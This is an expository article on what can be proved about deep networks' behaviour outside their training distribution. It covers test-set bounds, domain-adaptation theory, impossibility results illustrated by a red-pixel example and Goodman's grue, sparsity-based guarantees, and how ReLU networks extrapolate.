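# Guarantees for how deep networks behave outside their training distribution

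## What a guarantee outside the training distribution would have to say

A deep neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Developers usually test networks on examples similar to those they learned from, and the best networks are very accurate on these. The same networks can fail on other kinds of input, sometimes while assigning high confidence to their wrong answers. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees, which are proved statements that a specified property of a network holds for a specified set of inputs or distributions under stated assumptions. Such proofs exist for small networks and narrow sets of inputs. Nobody has a general method for large networks given unfamiliar inputs, partly because it is hard to work out what the guarantee should state.

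### How a network learns, and how people test it

A network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and gives out another list, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". The numbers pass through a series of layers (hence "deep"). Each layer multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed operation. A large network has billions of weights. Once they are fixed, so is the output for every possible input, including inputs that no one will ever try.

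A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of training examples. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a mistake, but training normally uses a smoother measure that responds to small steps. A low loss on the training examples proves little about how the network will do on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a program that memorises every training example and looks up the answer. It scores perfectly on those examples but can only guess at anything new. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives a medical example in which a contorted boundary separates all the sick patients in the training records from all the healthy ones but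 misclassifies new patients, while a plain curve that gets a few training records wrong does better on them.

To say anything exact about new cases, theorists assume that the examples come from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which fixes how likely each pair of input and correct answer is. They also assume that the examples are sampled independently, so no draw affects another. *Basics of generalization theory*, a set of Princeton University course notes, defines both the average loss on the examples in hand and the expected loss on a fresh draw from the distribution. Nobody can observe the expected loss directly. With the 0-or-1 loss, the expected loss is the true error, which is the share of mistakes over the whole distribution.

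### The guarantee that a test set gives

Developers estimate the true error by holding back some examples, the test set, and counting mistakes on them. How good is the estimate? An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 answers this. Write $\hat R$ for the error on $n$ test examples and $R_P$ for the true error under the training distribution $P$. Then, for any margin $t$,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat R - R_P| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

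Set the right-hand side to 0.05 and $n$ to 10,000, a common size for a test set of images, and the margin comes out at $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a network gets 300 of the 10,000 images wrong, its true error lies between about 1.6% and 4.4%, at 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. (Dive into Deep Learning uses the one-sided form of the inequality, which gives 1.2 points for the same test set and asks for roughly 15,000 examples to reach a margin of one point.)

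This guarantee requires only that the network be fixed before anyone looks at the test images and that those images be independent draws from $P$. It does not depend on the number of weights, the number of layers or the method of training, so it holds for networks of any size.

Developers often break the condition that the network be fixed before testing. If they score twenty networks on one test set, and each score has a 5% chance of misleading them, they will get one misleading score on average. If they redesign a network after seeing its score, the new design depends on the test set. Fresh test images solve these problems, but they don't repair a failure of the other condition.

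### Where the argument breaks

Hoeffding's inequality relates an average of independent draws to the expected value of one draw. For a test image from $P$, that expected value is the error under $P$. Now put the network to work where inputs come from another distribution, $Q$. The test average still closes in on $R_P$, and the number that matters has become $R_Q$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

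$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f),$$

where $f$ is the network and $\Delta$ is the price of changing distributions. A million test images from $P$ would shrink the margin on $R_P$ to about 0.14 points and leave $\Delta$ exactly as unknown as before.

Inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a distribution other than the training distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Other UN documents are in-distribution, but the messages that ordinary users type, with their slang and short sentences, are OOD. Even an ordinary-looking sentence can be OOD, because the term refers to where an input came from.

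Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution encountered in use. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that people in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so the distribution shifts when a mountain hospital adopts a diagnostic model trained on coastal patients. Covariate shift is the milder case in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for each input does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of training on photographs of cats and dogs and testing on cartoons, where a drawn cat is still a cat. The hospital's shift may not be a covariate shift, because a blood oxygen reading that signals illness at sea level could be normal at high altitude.

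The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If a doorbell camera records only by day, night scenes are outside the support of its footage. Some shifts keep the same support and change only the proportions. The University of Pennsylvania course notes *distribution shift* give the example of a move from half dogs and half cats to 90% dogs.

A made-up case shows how much a guarantee depends on the support of the training distribution. Suppose that a network errs on 2% of photographs and 30% of cartoons, and that cartoons make up a tenth of the training distribution. Its true error there is 4.8%, which a good test set will confirm. If the proportions reverse in use, the error rises to 27.2%. A given cartoon is now nine times as likely as it was in training, a multiple known as the density ratio. Under covariate shift, the error in use cannot exceed the largest density ratio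 times the original error, which gives a loose but valid bound of 43.2%. If the training distribution had contained no cartoons, the ratio would be infinite and the bound vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, like "the error is at most 100%". A short proof shows that data alone cannot fill that gap.

Even the 43.2% figure depends on knowing how large the density ratio gets and that the correct answers don't change. Zhao warns against naming a shift without checking whether the part assumed to be stable plausibly is, and adds that estimating a density ratio for high-dimensional inputs is itself an OOD problem.

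### The parts of a guarantee and the forms it can take

Any guarantee specifies a property, the inputs or distributions for which it holds, the assumptions it needs, and the networks it covers. Under the test-set guarantee, the true error is within 1.4 points of the measured error, with a 5% chance that the sample is misleading. This guarantee holds only for $P$, assumes independent draws and a network fixed beforehand, and covers any network. Extending it beyond $P$ requires a weaker property, stronger assumptions or a narrower set of networks. Arjovsky argues that out-of-distribution generalisation cannot be solved without assumptions about the task, and that these must be weak enough to hold in real problems but strong enough to be useful.

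Some guarantees hold for every input in a region. A typical region contains all images whose pixels each differ from those of one photograph by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, and a typical property is that the network gives them all the same label. Such a guarantee does not involve probability, so it holds whether the image was chosen at random or by an attacker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that a network cannot learn this kind of robustness from data alone, because it concerns inputs that are not in the data set. Establishing it requires a proof about the particular network, which verification software can supply for some aircraft controllers and image classifiers. The main weakness is the choice of region, since a set of barely altered photographs of a dog does not include the same dog seen from behind.

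Other guarantees, such as the test-set guarantee, hold on average over one distribution. That distribution need not be $P$; anyone who can collect labelled examples from $Q$ can run the Hoeffding calculation there. But a network with a 3% error rate could still be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 3% of the inputs. Conformal prediction also depends on one distribution. It outputs a set of candidate labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. Zhao calls it "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". The guarantee requires no knowledge of the distribution, but the calibration examples and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

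A more ambitious guarantee covers every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Here Arjovsky measures a network by its worst case,

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a family of possible environments and $R^e$ is the error in environment $e$. One such family contains all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of $P$, which is roughly the least average distance by which one would have to move examples from $P$ to turn them into examples from the other distribution. Everything then turns on the family. If it admits environments with arbitrary labels, no network can do well, and if it is narrow it may leave out the shift that actually happens. Arjovsky concedes a further drawback: the hardest environment dominates the maximum, so two networks can tie on it although one is worse everywhere else. He considers averaging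 over environments according to how likely they are, and objects that people can seldom write down such probabilities.

Finally, a guarantee may apply only when the inputs pass a check. In testable learning, the learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the place of use, and must either output a predictor with low error there or reject the inputs. This partly removes the need to assume a benign shift, but the guarantee must also include how often the check passes. Zhao describes a medical classifier that declines every image from a new scanner, so that the few answers it does give are excellent but the hospital gains very little.

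### Proofs and track records

Most of the confidence people place in deep networks rests on a track record rather than a guarantee. According to Dive into Deep Learning, classical theory would require perhaps trillions of training examples to guarantee in advance that a deep network generalises, whereas in practice thousands often suffice. So practitioners use methods that worked on similar problems and check the result afterwards.

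We can estimate how much evidence a track record provides. Suppose that a network has done well in 50 hospitals. If those hospitals were independent draws from some population of hospitals, Hoeffding's inequality with $n = 50$ implies, with 95% confidence, that the network's average error across that population is within about 19 percentage points of its average error in the 50. That bound is weak, and it does not limit the error at any single hospital. It also does not apply if the next hospital differs from the population in some systematic way, for example because it uses a scanner that none of the others had. A proof also gives no guarantee when its assumptions are false, but it states those assumptions explicitly, so people can check them.

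Generalisation bounds for deep networks have improved, but the best current ones still assume that the distribution does not change. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) take a network whose error they cannot bound directly, find a surrogate network whose error they can bound, and count how often the two disagree on unlabelled examples. At 99% confidence, their tightest bounds are 1.79% for a network that reads handwritten digits (test error 0.50%) and 17.36% for one that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes (test error 5.84%). An older kind of bound, based on the size of the weights, exceeds 300 million percent on the same digits. Both the bound on the surrogate and the count of disagreements require independent samples from the same distribution, so neither is guaranteed to hold after a shift.

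### Looking inside the network

A mechanistic abstraction is a simpler description of the computation inside a network, with a stated correspondence between the parts of the description and the parts of the network. For a network that adds two-digit numbers, the description might be the addition method taught in school, plus a record of which internal values hold the carried digit. Test scores and track records come only from a sample of the network's inputs and outputs, but the weights determine its output on every input. If someone could extract from the weights a description short enough to reason about, that reasoning might apply to inputs that no test has covered.

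The essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* calls for universal claims over bounded domains, for instance that one part of a network can never activate a forbidden feature on a given set of inputs, and argues that only formal methods can make such claims precise. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a definition of this kind for circuits, which are subnetworks that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. The circuit's output, computed with the rest of the network held at fixed values, must stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output on every input in a continuous region. This guarantees faithfulness, which is how closely an abstraction matches the network. Showing that the network is correct would require a further argument that the circuit's answers are right.

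Faithfulness also holds only for a stated set of inputs. The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* constructs an abstraction that passes the formal test on one set but gives a wrong prediction for an input outside it, and its author doubts there is an easy fix. The problem seems to be common in practice. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that current methods for finding circuits lack robustness and fail to generalise to OOD data. It proposes a method with a proof that the circuit stays stable when up to a set number of the examples used to find it, such as five, are inserted, deleted or replaced. Its claim that the resulting circuits generalise better to OOD data rests on experiments.

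## The red-pixel example and the limits of what training data can prove

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and the top-left pixel of every training photograph happens to be red. The network does very well on new photographs from the same source. Then it receives one whose top-left pixel is yellow. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) chose this example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* because nobody seriously expects a good image classifier to fail on it, yet classical learning theory cannot rule out the failure.

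Two rules fit the training labels perfectly. The plain rule answers "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. The switching rule does the same when the pixel is red and swaps the answers when it is yellow. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The plain rule outputs $x$, and the switching rule outputs $x \oplus y$, where $\oplus$ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. Every training photograph has a red pixel, so the rules agree on all of them, but they disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Aaronson and colleagues add that a neural network can represent the two rules almost equally easily, so we cannot dismiss the switching rule as one a network could not represent.

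### No learner can be right in both worlds

Two worlds could have identical training photographs but different rules for the correct label. In the plain world, the correct label is always the animal in the picture. In the switching world, the correct labels swap whenever the pixel is not red. Such a rule would be strange for animal pictures, but an input's meaning can depend on its context. For example, the same blood oxygen reading can mean different things at different altitudes.

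A learner is any procedure that turns training data into a rule. Because it receives the same data in both worlds, it cannot adjust its rule to the world it is in. Every answer it gives about a yellow-pixel photograph is right in one world and wrong in the other. So if its error on such photographs is $e$ in the plain world, it is $1 - e$ in the switching world, and one of those figures is at least 50%. No learner can therefore have a better worst case than a coin toss, which has an expected error of 50% in both worlds.

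More training photographs don't help, since they all have red pixels. Unlabelled photographs with yellow pixels don't help either, because they are the same in both worlds. One labelled yellow-pixel photograph would be enough to choose between these two rules, but not to rule out a third rule that switches only for green pixels. A learner that may decline to answer can avoid the mistake only by declining. Zhao states the general result as a "support mismatch impossibility": if two tasks differ only on inputs that the training distribution never produces, no learner with labels from that distribution alone can guarantee low error on both.

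The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this argument in 1946, with a riddle about the invented word "grue". In Aaronson and colleagues' version, something is grue if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far supports "emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it supports "emeralds are green". The date plays the same role as the pixel's colour in the red-pixel example.

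The standard reply appeals to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, since "grue" brings in a date for no reason. Goodman answered that simplicity depends on vocabulary. If "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", and green would seem contrived to them.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make the same point by counting. Suppose a function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we have observed $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible values of $f(0)$. One is $f(x)=x$, which most people would guess and which gives $f(0)=0$. Another is the remainder when $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$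 is divided by 19, which gives $f(0)=9$. This second function belongs to a family of 361 functions, the same size as the family of straight lines that contains $f(x)=x$, so a preference for small families does not decide between the two.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past experience alone cannot tell us which kind of rule to expect. If we treat each problem solved so far as one observation, then predicting the next problem is another learning problem, and the same count applies. This count gives equal weight to every function, including an enormous number with no pattern, and we have no reason to think that all functions are equally likely in the real world. But that objection already relies on an assumption that did not come from the data. They propose favouring short computer programs, given the information the learner already has. They concede that a program's length depends on the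 language it is written in, and that the ideal version of their method is not computable.

### The domain-adaptation bound

If some assumption is unavoidable, the next step is to find one that leads to a useful bound. Domain adaptation is the study of learners that train on one distribution and work on another. Its best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write $P$ for the training distribution, $Q$ for the distribution in use, and $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of rules that the learner can choose from, such as every function that one network can compute under some setting of its weights. Then for every rule $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

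$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

The term $R_P(h)$ is the rule's true error under the training distribution, which an ordinary test set can estimate.

The middle term measures how far apart the two distributions are, counting only differences that matter to rules in $\mathcal{H}$. Take any two rules $h$ and $h'$, and compare how often they disagree under $P$ with how often they disagree under $Q$. Half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence is the largest gap that any pair can produce:

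$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P,Q) = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \left|\Pr_P[h \ne h'] - \Pr_Q[h \ne h']\right|.$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of errors under $P$ and $Q$ that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. If no rule does well on both distributions, $\lambda$ is large.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the rule that achieves $\lambda$. Under $Q$, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement under $Q$ exceeds their disagreement under $P$ by at most half the divergence. Under $P$, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound. For example, if the training-distribution error is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and the joint error is 3%, the error in use is at most 10%.

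An advantage of the bound is that the divergence can be estimated without labels, by training a classifier on a mix of inputs from the two distributions to tell which distribution each came from. The classifier's output must mark where two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. If the best such classifier is no better than chance, the estimated half-divergence is 0; at 60% accuracy it is 0.2, and at perfect accuracy it is 1. But the bound must include an allowance for sampling error in this estimate. The allowance grows with the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a deep network, keeping the allowance in this bound below 10 percentage points would take roughly 80 billion unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

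The unlabelled inputs also have to come from deployment, so nobody can compute the divergence beforehand. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by the independent researcher Poudel (2026), illustrates the problem with 25 years of stock indices. When Poudel supplied the share of crisis periods that followed training, a penalty based on this divergence tracked the gap between training and later performance, with a rank correlation of 0.729. An estimate from the training period alone showed no significant correlation.

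The joint error $\lambda$ is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the correct labels for the data the network meets in use. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the field's proven bounds, and about two thirds of the entries contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

For the red pixel, the bound is vacuous. The plain rule and the switching rule agree on every training photograph and disagree on every yellow-pixel photograph, so the half-divergence is 1. In the plain world, the training-distribution error and $\lambda$ can both be 0, but the bound is still 100%, even for the plain rule, which makes no mistakes. The bound covers every rule in $\mathcal{H}$ at once, so including the switching rule makes it vacuous for the others too. Aaronson and colleagues think the divergence is almost never small in real problems.

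One remedy is to delete the pixel before training, which makes the two sets of photographs look alike and reduces the divergence to 0. This works perfectly in the plain world but fails in the switching world, where no rule that ignores the pixel can be right both in training and in use. There, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, and a learner with no training error gets every yellow-pixel photograph wrong. Many methods for deep networks use a subtler version of this remedy: they learn internal features that look the same under both distributions. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which such features and a low training error do not lead to a low error in use.

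### Why covariate shift is not enough

Many methods of domain adaptation assume covariate shift, meaning that the correct output for each input stays fixed. This assumption holds even in the switching world, where a cat with a red pixel always has one label and a cat with a yellow pixel always has the other. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) whether covariate shift could replace either of the other conditions in the bound, a small divergence and a small joint error. Their learner receives labelled examples from training and unlabelled inputs from use, and it may process them in any way.

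They proved that covariate shift and a small joint error together are not enough. In a simplified version of their construction, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each available rule answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Training inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, and their labels are 1 except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are 0. In use, every input lies above 0.99, and the correct answers are all 1 in one world and all 0 in the other. Above 0.99, training inputs fall on odd multiples of some tiny spacing and inputs in use fall on even multiples. No input occurs in both training and use, so none changes its label, and covariate shift holds in both worlds.

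In each world, some threshold makes no mistakes in use and few in training. If the answers in use are 1, a threshold at the top of the range does this, with errors on 2% of training inputs, and if they are 0, a threshold at 0.97 does, with errors on 1%. The joint error is therefore at most 2%, but the learner cannot tell which threshold to use. As with the red pixel, the learner's errors in the two worlds add up to 100%. The theorem states that for any learner and any number of examples, there is a world in which the learner's error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

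The same construction undermines a popular technique called re-weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs in use. Ordinary training would choose the threshold at 0.97, because it misclassifies only 1% of the training examples, and would output 0 for every input in use. Re-weighting concentrates on the training examples above 0.99, which all have label 1, so it outputs 1 for every input in use. This cuts the error from 100% to 0% if the correct answers are 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are 0.

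Covariate shift and a small divergence do not suffice either. Suppose 500 training points, all labeled 0, alternate with 500 points in use across the whole range. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, and no interval contains more than one extra point of either kind, so the half-divergence is only 0.2%. Yet the points in use could all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1. If they are all labeled 1, no threshold does well on both sets, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. A small divergence and a small joint error do suffice together, so covariate shift adds nothing when both hold and cannot make up for the absence of either.

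Interleaved points are contrived, and we could exclude them by assuming that nearby inputs usually have the same label. But this would be a further assumption about the task, and the data we have could not prove it.

### Bounding how much likelier an input can become

A stronger assumption adds a limit on the density ratio to covariate shift. If no input becomes more than $w$ times likelier in use than it was in training, each mistake contributes at most $w$ times as much to the error, so

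$$R_Q(h) \le w \, R_P(h).$$

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, use this inequality to show that any efficiently learnable class of rules is still efficiently learnable under such a shift, and that the number of examples needed grows polynomially in $w$. If a network of any size errs on 1% of inputs in training and the ratio is at most 10, it errs on at most 10% in use.

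Ratios rarely stay so small when inputs have many features. Suppose an input has $n$ independent features, and one value of each becomes 10% more likely in use. An input with all of those values becomes $1.1^n$ times as likely. With 49 features the ratio is about 107, so a 1% error in training no longer implies anything about the error in use. With 100 features the ratio is nearly 14,000.

The bound fails outside the support of the training distribution. A photograph with a yellow pixel had probability zero in training, so no finite $w$ exists. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version with a slightly weaker requirement. It guarantees an error of at most $\epsilon$ in use if every set of inputs with probability at least $\epsilon$ in use had a reasonable probability in training. The network can therefore meet a few entirely new inputs, as long as their total probability in use is below $\epsilon$.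 This doesn't help if every photograph in use has a yellow pixel.

Researchers disagree about how much a bounded ratio helps. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* showed that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Pagnoni and colleagues restate a result of this kind for a ratio of at most 2. For 10-by-10 images of black or white pixels, with a 5% error and a 5% chance of failure, it implies that some tasks require about $10^{15}$ examples. Pagnoni and colleagues object that these tasks are just as hard without any shift, because the labels follow no pattern that a learner could pick up from fewer examples. This seems right to us as far as it goes. The inequality above starts from a rule with a low training error, and in the hard cases nobody can find one.

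### Rules that depend on few features

None of these bounds explains why we expect an ordinary classifier to cope with the yellow pixel. Aaronson and colleagues propose sparsity as the explanation. A rule is $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of the $n$ input features. In their model of the grue riddle, the two features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green" depends on one feature and "emeralds are grue" depends on both, so a learner restricted to 1-sparse rules cannot choose grue.

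Their theorem assumes that the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse and that the learner picks a $k$-sparse rule $h$ that makes no mistakes on the training examples. Let $A$ be the set of features on which $h$ or $f$ depends. If the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge C\,\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H}_k) + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every such $h$ has an error of at most $\epsilon$, under every distribution that matches the training distribution on the features in $A$. Here $C$ is a constant that the authors leave unspecified, and $\mathcal{H}_k$ is the class of rules available on any given $k$ features. All the other features may change arbitrarily, even to values that never occurred in training.

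The proof is short. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features in $A$. If these features have the same distribution in training and in use, $h$ and $f$ disagree equally often in both.

The term $k\log n$ accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. For an image with a million pixels and rules that depend on 20 of them, the term is about 276. If the rules are linear (a weighted sum compared with a threshold), the VC dimension adds 21. Linear rules that depend on all the pixels have a VC dimension of about a million.

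$A$ has to include the features that the learned rule depends on as well as those that the true rule depends on. In the plain world, the true rule does not depend on the pixel. If the learner also picks the plain rule, $A$ excludes the pixel and the guarantee holds for yellow-pixel photographs. If the learner picks the switching rule, $A$ includes the pixel, whose distribution has changed, so the guarantee does not apply. In the switching world, the guarantee does not apply to any learned rule, because the true rule depends on the pixel.

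The match must also be joint. Two features could each be 0 half the time in both distributions, and yet always be equal in training and always differ in use. Aaronson and colleagues relax the match to a bounded ratio on the features in $A$, at the price of more examples. They also extend the theorem to cases where no rule is perfect. With a relaxation factor $r$ (1 for an exact match and smaller for a looser one), the error in use is then at most

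$$\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest error that any available rule achieves in training. If that is 3%, the joint error is 8% and $r$ is one half, the bound is 22% plus $\epsilon$. The joint error, which nobody can measure without labels from use, has returned.

Sparsity answers Goodman only if the features have already been chosen. If we replace the emerald feature with one that equals it before 2030 and is its opposite afterwards, the grue rule depends on that one feature, while the green rule depends on two. Aaronson and colleagues accept this and assume from the start that experience arrives through distinguished features, such as sight and sound. The assumption is doubtful for photographs, because the input features are pixels rather than "cat or dog". A rule that recognises cats presumably depends on a great many pixels.

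### Rules that depend on few directions

The second theorem, on subspace juntas, partly deals with this. A subspace junta is a rule that depends on its input only through a few weighted sums. It has the form $f(x) = g(Wx)$, where $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, $W$ is a table of weights that turns $x$ into $k$ sums, and $g$ is any function of those sums. The rule "is the average brightness above one half?" depends on every pixel, so it is not sparse, but it needs just one weighted sum. Unlike sparsity, this structure is preserved when the coordinates are rotated. It also suits neural networks, whose first layer computes weighted sums of the input.

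The guarantee has the same form as before. The set $A$ becomes the subspace spanned by the weighted sums in both the learned rule and the true rule, and the two distributions must match when projected onto it. If both rules use only average brightness, the photographs seen after training could show entirely different scenes from the training photographs, as long as average brightness had the same distribution.

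This generality raises the number of examples needed. Limiting the complexity of $g$ is not enough, because the authors show that the resulting class can have infinite VC dimension even when $g$ is one fixed function. For a broad family that includes networks built from piecewise-linear units, they prove a finite bound whose main term is proportional to $kn$. With a million pixels and 20 weighted sums, $kn$ is 20 million, whereas the term for searching among sparse rules is 276. They also show that some growth in proportion to $n$ is unavoidable.

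### How far this reaches into deep networks

In their introduction, Aaronson and colleagues note that modern networks have too high a VC dimension, and too few training examples, for the classical theorems to explain their success. Their own theorems have the same problem, because the formula still includes the VC dimension. But we can avoid it for a single finished network, because the step in the proof that carries the error from one distribution to the other does not involve the VC dimension. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 held-out photographs are enough to measure the error of a network of any size to within 1.4 percentage points. That estimate and its margin also hold in use if the network and the true rule depend only on features whose joint distribution stays the same.

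The theorems describe what follows if training selects sparse rules, but they don't imply that it does. The authors list explicit algorithms for finding the relevant subspace as an open problem. Their one experiment used logistic regression, a far simpler method than a deep network, to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on four fifths of their data on 81,451 people in California, held back the rest, and then tested on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, but only 287 belonged to the standard version of the task. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed many of them to exactly zero, and the authors varied the strength of this penalty.

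With about 100 columns in use, balanced accuracy (which weights the two income groups equally) was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was 87.6% on held-out Californians and 77.3% on Texans. A test set from California could hardly have distinguished the two models. Reducing the number of columns to eight did not help further, as accuracy on Texans was then 81.7%. The authors present this only as an association, because they compared the columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns their joint distribution, and they do not know which features the true rule depends on. Some of the drop may also come from how they prepared the data, since categories that occur only in California became columns of zeros in Texas.

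Those models were sparse because they were trained with a sparsity penalty. An ordinary image network applies non-zero weights to every pixel, so its output depends at least slightly on each one. Under a strict reading of the theorem, $A$ then contains every pixel, and the guarantee covers only distributions that match the training distribution completely. The subspace version has the same problem unless the first layer discards most of the directions in its input.

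Checking one suspected feature is easy. To test the top-left pixel, we can recolour it in a few thousand photographs and count how often the network's answer changes. Training photographs from several sources, with different colours in that pixel, would expose the switching rule in much the same way. But the recolouring test requires somebody to suspect that pixel first. A rule might switch only when two particular pixels change together, and a million pixels form about 500 billion pairs. Inspecting the network also cannot reveal which features the true rule uses. We are confident that the corner pixel is irrelevant to telling cats from dogs because we know about animals, but we may have no such knowledge for a medical scan.

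A natural repair is to apply the theorem to a sparse approximation of the network. If the approximation disagrees with the network on 1% of the inputs in use, the guarantee weakens by one percentage point. Aaronson and colleagues do not pursue this, and it runs into the same obstacle. The 1% has to hold for inputs in use, but every corner pixel in the training photographs is red, so checking the approximation on them would not show whether it had dropped the switch.

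## A network fitted to a curve, and what it does beyond the data

Training data cannot establish the correct answer for inputs outside the region they cover. The network's output for those inputs is easier to know because the weights determine it, and in one very common kind of network it follows a simple pattern.

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, in each layer. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so its graph is two straight pieces joined at a kink. Adding or scaling such functions, or feeding one into another, produces only more straight pieces, so the graph of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight segments. A network with many inputs divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and in each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

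These regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one never re-enters it. Since there are finitely many regions, every straight path eventually enters one and stays there. From that point on, the network is exactly linear along the path, regardless of its weights or number of layers.

Suppose a network has fitted $x^2$ almost perfectly between −1 and 1. The curve has slope 2 at $x=1$, so in an idealised case the network continues at that slope beyond that point and outputs $2x-1$. It outputs 5 instead of 9 at $x=3$, and 19 instead of 100 at $x=10$. The error is $x^2-(2x-1)=(x-1)^2$, the square of the distance from the edge of the data.

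A closer fit barely changes this. If $n$ equal segments join points on the curve, the largest error between −1 and 1 is $1/n^2$. Going from 10 segments to 100 cuts that error from 0.01 to 0.0001, but raises the output at $x=10$ only from 17.2 to 18.8.

Networks with smoother units also extrapolate poorly. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with a network of 64 GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in the transformers behind language models. At $x=200$ the network gave about 1,100 instead of the correct 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

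### When the straight continuation is right

A straight continuation can be correct if the target is straight. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out when a trained network finds the right line. They analysed infinitely wide networks trained in infinitesimal steps, a limit called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, where training reduces to a simpler method that mathematicians can solve exactly. For a two-layer ReLU network in this regime, they proved that the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, and that at distance $t$ its difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. This proof gives a rate, whereas counting regions shows only that the network eventually becomes linear. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside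 the training range.

Their positive result concerns linear targets. If the support of the training distribution includes points in every direction from the origin, the network converges to the correct function everywhere as the number of examples grows. With $d$ inputs, $2d$ carefully chosen examples are enough. When the experimenters held one input constant in training, or restricted some inputs to negative values, the errors outside the data were much larger. The red pixel breaks the condition in the same way, because the training data can't determine the effect of an input that never varies.

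This theorem does not contradict the impossibility results for learners, because it assumes that the target is linear everywhere rather than inferring this from the data.

A network needs the right non-linearity in its architecture to follow a curved target beyond the training data. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolates quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one does not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

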